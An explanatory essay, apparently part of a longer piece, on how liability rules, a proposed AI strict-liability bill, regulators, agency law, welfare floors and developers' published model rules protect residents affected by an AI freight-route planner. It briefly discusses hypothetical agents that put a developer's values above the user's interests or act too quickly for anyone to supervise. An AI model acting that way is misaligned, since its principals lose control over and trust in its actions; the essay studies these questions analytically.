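| Liability rule | Plan A, and the company pays €600,000 | Plan B, because damages would cost more than the detour |
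| Property rule | Plan A if every resident sells consent for less than €900,000 in total, otherwise Plan B | Plan B |

In both cases, the liability rule produces the cheaper outcome for the company and district together, without requiring anyone's agreement. The company adds the damages it expects to pay to the cost of each plan, so the planner takes account of harm it would otherwise ignore. A property rule can fail in the first case because a single hold-out among 12,000 people could block the route. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (Coleman and Kraus, 1986) explains that a liability rule avoids this by letting the buyer pay damages instead of negotiating, which helps most when negotiation is expensive.

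*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, on the blog Truth on the Market, gives the usual rule of thumb that property rules suit harm that is hard to value and parties who can bargain easily, while liability rules suit harm that is easy to value and parties who can't. The residents fit neither description, because lost sleep is hard to value but 12,000 people are hard to bargain with. The downstream state is a single party and its river is hard to value, so the same reasoning favours requiring its consent.

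Much depends on whether the court sets compensation at the right amount. If the residents lose €100 each and the court awards them €50 each, the company keeps Plan A and saves €300,000 a year, while the residents bear €600,000 of uncompensated harm.

### Where payment fails

Some people with a good claim never make one. If the true harm is €1.2 million, the company will switch to Plan B only if it expects to pay for at least 75% of it. If half the residents never claim, Plan A remains cheaper.

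Harm that nobody can trace to its cause is harder to compensate. Suppose the district normally has 30 heart attacks a year and the night traffic adds three. Each of the 33 victims can show only a 9% chance that the lorries were responsible. Civil courts usually require a claimant to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury, so all 33 would lose and the company would pay nothing. A court could instead award each victim 9% of the full damages. The company would pay the right total, but most of the money would go to people whom the lorries had not harmed. Courts accept this approach only in a few kinds of case.

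A company also cannot pay more than it has. An operator with €20 million in assets might adopt a plan with a 1% chance of causing a €500 million disaster. The expected harm is €5 million, but the operator can lose at most €20 million, so its expected loss is only €200,000. It would therefore refuse to spend €1 million on a precaution that removed the danger. Compulsory insurance would help, because the insurer would charge a premium closer to €5 million or insist on the precaution. But insurers are reluctant to cover risks they cannot estimate, and new uses of AI often carry such risks.

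Finally, money cannot undo a death. A liability rule would allow a company to go ahead with a plan it expected to kill three people, if it paid their families. Few people would accept that, which is one reason safety law forbids some risks outright. Calabresi and Melamed have a third category, inalienability, for entitlements the holder may not sell even to a willing buyer.

### A model bill for strict liability

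The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has proposed a model bill that American states could adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. The bill would impose strict liability, which means that a company must pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The law already treats blasting and storing explosives this way. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, the institute's July 2026 summary of the bill, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories hold the evidence about design, training and safety.

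The bill covers developers that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. They would be liable if a general-purpose model caused any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

Deaths and injuries count whether they come from one event or build up over 12 months. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. If several frontier developers had contributed to the model, victims could recover the full amount from any of them, which would give some protection if one went bankrupt. But the bill does not require anyone to carry insurance. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

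The residents would gain almost nothing from the bill. The freight company knew the streets and chose the route, but the bill exempts it because it uses a model and does not develop one. Other laws would still apply to the company. The bill also excludes planners built for a single narrow task. The 12-month count could matter if many companies used the same general-purpose model. If their plans caused three deaths a year in each of 34 towns, the total would be 102 and the developer could be liable. The families would not have to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the deaths, and the developer could readily reply that an executive had approved each plan.

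Victims may sue only after they have suffered catastrophic harm. The state's attorney general may ask a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure. It is less clear whether the attorney general could act before a catastrophe, since liability depends on one.

### A regulator who decides for everyone

London has restricted heavy lorries at night and at weekends since 1985. Operators of lorries over 18 tonnes need permission to leave the main roads during those hours, and must keep their use of other streets to a minimum. Residents don't have to prove that they lost sleep to benefit from the restriction, and an operator's planner can treat it as a constraint.

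The best argument for relying on regulators is that they can protect people who never complain. A regulator can also consider the households beside Plan B's motorway, who might never come up in a lawsuit between the company and the residents. The company also gets one decision from one body, with reasons that a court can check, whereas separate objectors might delay it several times.

The regulator may, however, come to serve the industry it oversees, which is known as capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. This is plausible in the freight case because the company has €900,000 a year at stake and can pay people to argue its side, while each resident might have €100. Regulators also depend on companies for technical knowledge. A US House committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose two crashes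 killed 346 people, described cases in which managers at the aviation regulator overruled their own experts at Boeing's request. An agency that oversees AI planning systems would face a similar gap in expertise.

Neglect is more common and harder to see. An agency with too few inspectors must ignore most of the problems it hears about, and people outside usually cannot force it to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should presume they may not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Someone who complains under the EU AI Act faces a similar difficulty.

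The US Clean Water Act offers a partial remedy when a regulator fails to act. A person affected by illegal pollution can sue the polluter after giving 60 days' notice, unless the government is already pursuing the case diligently. This gives the regulator the first chance to act. It seems better than relying on the regulator alone, though it only helps people enforce limits that already exist.

### Third parties in agency law

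Agency law governs people who act on behalf of others, such as a buyer who signs contracts for a company. The agent acts for the principal and under the principal's control. The law also protects the third party, the person with whom the agent deals. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe three of these protections:

- **Disclosure.** If the agent reveals whom it represents, the contract binds the principal. If it conceals this, the third party can hold the agent to the deal.
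- **Apparent authority.** A company that gives someone the title of vice-president may have to honour a contract that person signs, even if it had privately forbidden the purchase.
- **Warranty of authority.** An agent who exceeds its authority must compensate the third party for any resulting loss.

Computer scientists usually consider only the AI agent and the person who sets its goal. Riedl and Desai want developers to train agents to disclose whom they represent and to be loyal to that person. Their example is bots that book restaurant tables and resell them. If a bot must name its customer, the restaurant can refuse the resellers and still accept a bot that represents a real diner.

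In the freight plan, these rules would protect the warehouse's landlord and the lorry companies, but not the residents, who have no deal with the company or its agents. Agency law does help bystanders when an employee wrongfully injures them in the course of work, because the employer must usually pay, for example if a driver carelessly hits a pedestrian. This would not help the residents, because driving lawfully down their street at 3 a.m. is not a wrong of this kind.

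A duty of loyalty could even make the residents worse off. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent that must buy a phonograph for under $500 and chooses the more expensive of two identical ones because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty. They consider this disloyal because the developer's values have cost the user money. By the same reasoning, a planner would be disloyal to the company if it ranked Plan B first out of concern for the neighbours without being told to consider them. The duty doesn't extend to illegal acts, so the residents' protection would again depend on whether a law limits night lorries.

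Desai and Riedl (*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, 2026) argue against applying rules for human agents directly to software. They use agency law as a list of harms to prevent, and rely partly on technical controls, such as the interfaces through which an agent must place orders and make payments. Kolt (*Governing AI Agents*, 2025) is less confident that familiar methods will work. A person who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website leaves most limits unstated, and the agent may act too quickly and obscurely for anyone to supervise it. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to determine who is liable. Visibility is probably the more useful of these for affected third parties, because they cannot claim compensation if they do not know whose agent harmed them.

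### Floors on harm

Designers can also write a limit on harm into the goal that an AI system pursues. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this for individuals or groups. The method uses people's choices between pairs of options, such as two patients who both need a kidney, to estimate how much weight each person gives to each measurable feature of the options, such as the years of life a patient would gain. It then summarises all of a system's decisions as a list of numbers, called the system's impact, which describes how far those decisions favour each feature on average.

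Person *n*'s welfare, *Uₙ*, is the sum of these numbers multiplied by that person's weights. Zero means that the person is no better or worse off than if the system had chosen at random. The designer decides how much each person counts, *wₙ*, sets a floor for each, *bₙ*, and looks for the system that

*maximises w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … , with Uₙ ≥ bₙ for everyone*

Because welfare is a weighted sum, ordinary optimisation software can find the plan that maximises it while keeping everyone at or above their floor. The solution is the same as if the designer had given extra weight to anyone who would otherwise have fallen below their floor. To protect a group, the designer replaces one person's preferences with the group's average.

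Wojtowicz and colleagues applied their framework to data on kidney allocation, food donations, dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare, and preferences between AI-written answers. In the last of these, which had 2,387 participants, both a system that maximised total welfare and the standard method of training AI on pooled human feedback left some people worse off than random choice would have. Floors kept everyone at or above the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it further. Most of the loss came from a few people whose floors forced the system to change its choices. The researchers do not express the loss as a percentage, but they prove that each further rise in the floors reduces average welfare by at least as much as the previous rise of the same size.

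The freight plan shows what such a floor might cost. If the residents lose €50 each, Plan A does €600,000 of harm, less than the €900,000 cost of the detour, so a planner that minimised the combined cost would keep every lorry in the district. If the designer limits the residents' loss to €20 each, and harm falls in proportion to traffic, the planner must send 60% of the lorries, or 240 a night, by motorway. The company then pays €540,000 for the detour and the residents still lose €240,000. This raises the combined cost by €180,000 a year, to €780,000, but the residents get the protection without having to object.

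The guarantee covers only a person's average welfare across all the system's decisions, so a planner could ruin the residents' sleep with one plan and make up for it with others. It also covers only the features that the designer included. If none of them measures noise, the floor does not protect sleep, and the households beside the motorway would need a floor of their own. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the floors holds considerable power, but leave open who that should be.

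### Developers' published rules

The rules that AI developers publish for their models' behaviour give some protection to people other than the user. One goal of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is to prevent models from causing serious harm to "users or others". *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a later explanation from OpenAI, repeats that goal, and the company also wants AI agents to control the side effects of their actions. When instructions conflict, a model follows a chain of command that runs from OpenAI through the developers who build on its models to the users. That chain would include the freight company but not its neighbours.

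*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's rules for Claude, defines principals as those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. For third parties, the model should give weight only to their interests. The document generally ranks ethical conduct, including avoiding harm, above helping principals, so the residents' interests could outweigh the company's wishes. But if a resident asked the company's Claude-based planner for a different route, the planner would have no duty to comply.

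How well models follow these rules is uncertain. In its own tests, OpenAI found that later versions of GPT-5 complied with the *Model Spec* in the mid-to-high 80s per cent of cases. The tests covered text conversations but not agents that carry out tasks, which are the systems most likely to affect third parties. OpenAI has since released newer models.

A resident could not enforce the rules either. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as a tool for training the model, not a binding statement or a source of legal liability. The paper recommends that such documents draw more explicitly on human rights principles and established business practices, which offer guidance on limiting harm and checking abuses of power. Serious harm is also a high threshold. A model might refuse to help poison a river but raise no objection to a cheaper lorry route,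 especially if the company never mentioned that people sleep beside it.

### Who estimates the harm

Floors and developers' rules both require someone to estimate the harm before the plan goes ahead. For the freight plan, that would be the company or its AI system. If the planner estimated the loss at €20 per resident when it was really €100, it would wrongly rank Plan A above Plan B, which is better once the loss exceeds €75. The decision could depend on an error that the residents would notice at once, such as a noise forecast that assumed their bedrooms faced away from the road, but neither safeguard would give them a way to correct it.

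Defenders of these safeguards can reply that residents have reason to exaggerate and that a noise engineer would estimate the noise better. That may well be true, but the company chooses the engineer and has reason to prefer a low estimate. A regulator could order a second opinion if it knew that the first was wrong. A liability rule lets residents dispute the estimate in court with their own evidence, but only after the lorries have started.

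The residents could get the estimate corrected without having a veto. The company could publish the planner's figure for the harm, and an independent body could hear evidence against it and order the company to redo the calculation. If the corrected figure were €60, Plan A would still win, but the residents would have standing to challenge the estimate, though not the plan itself.
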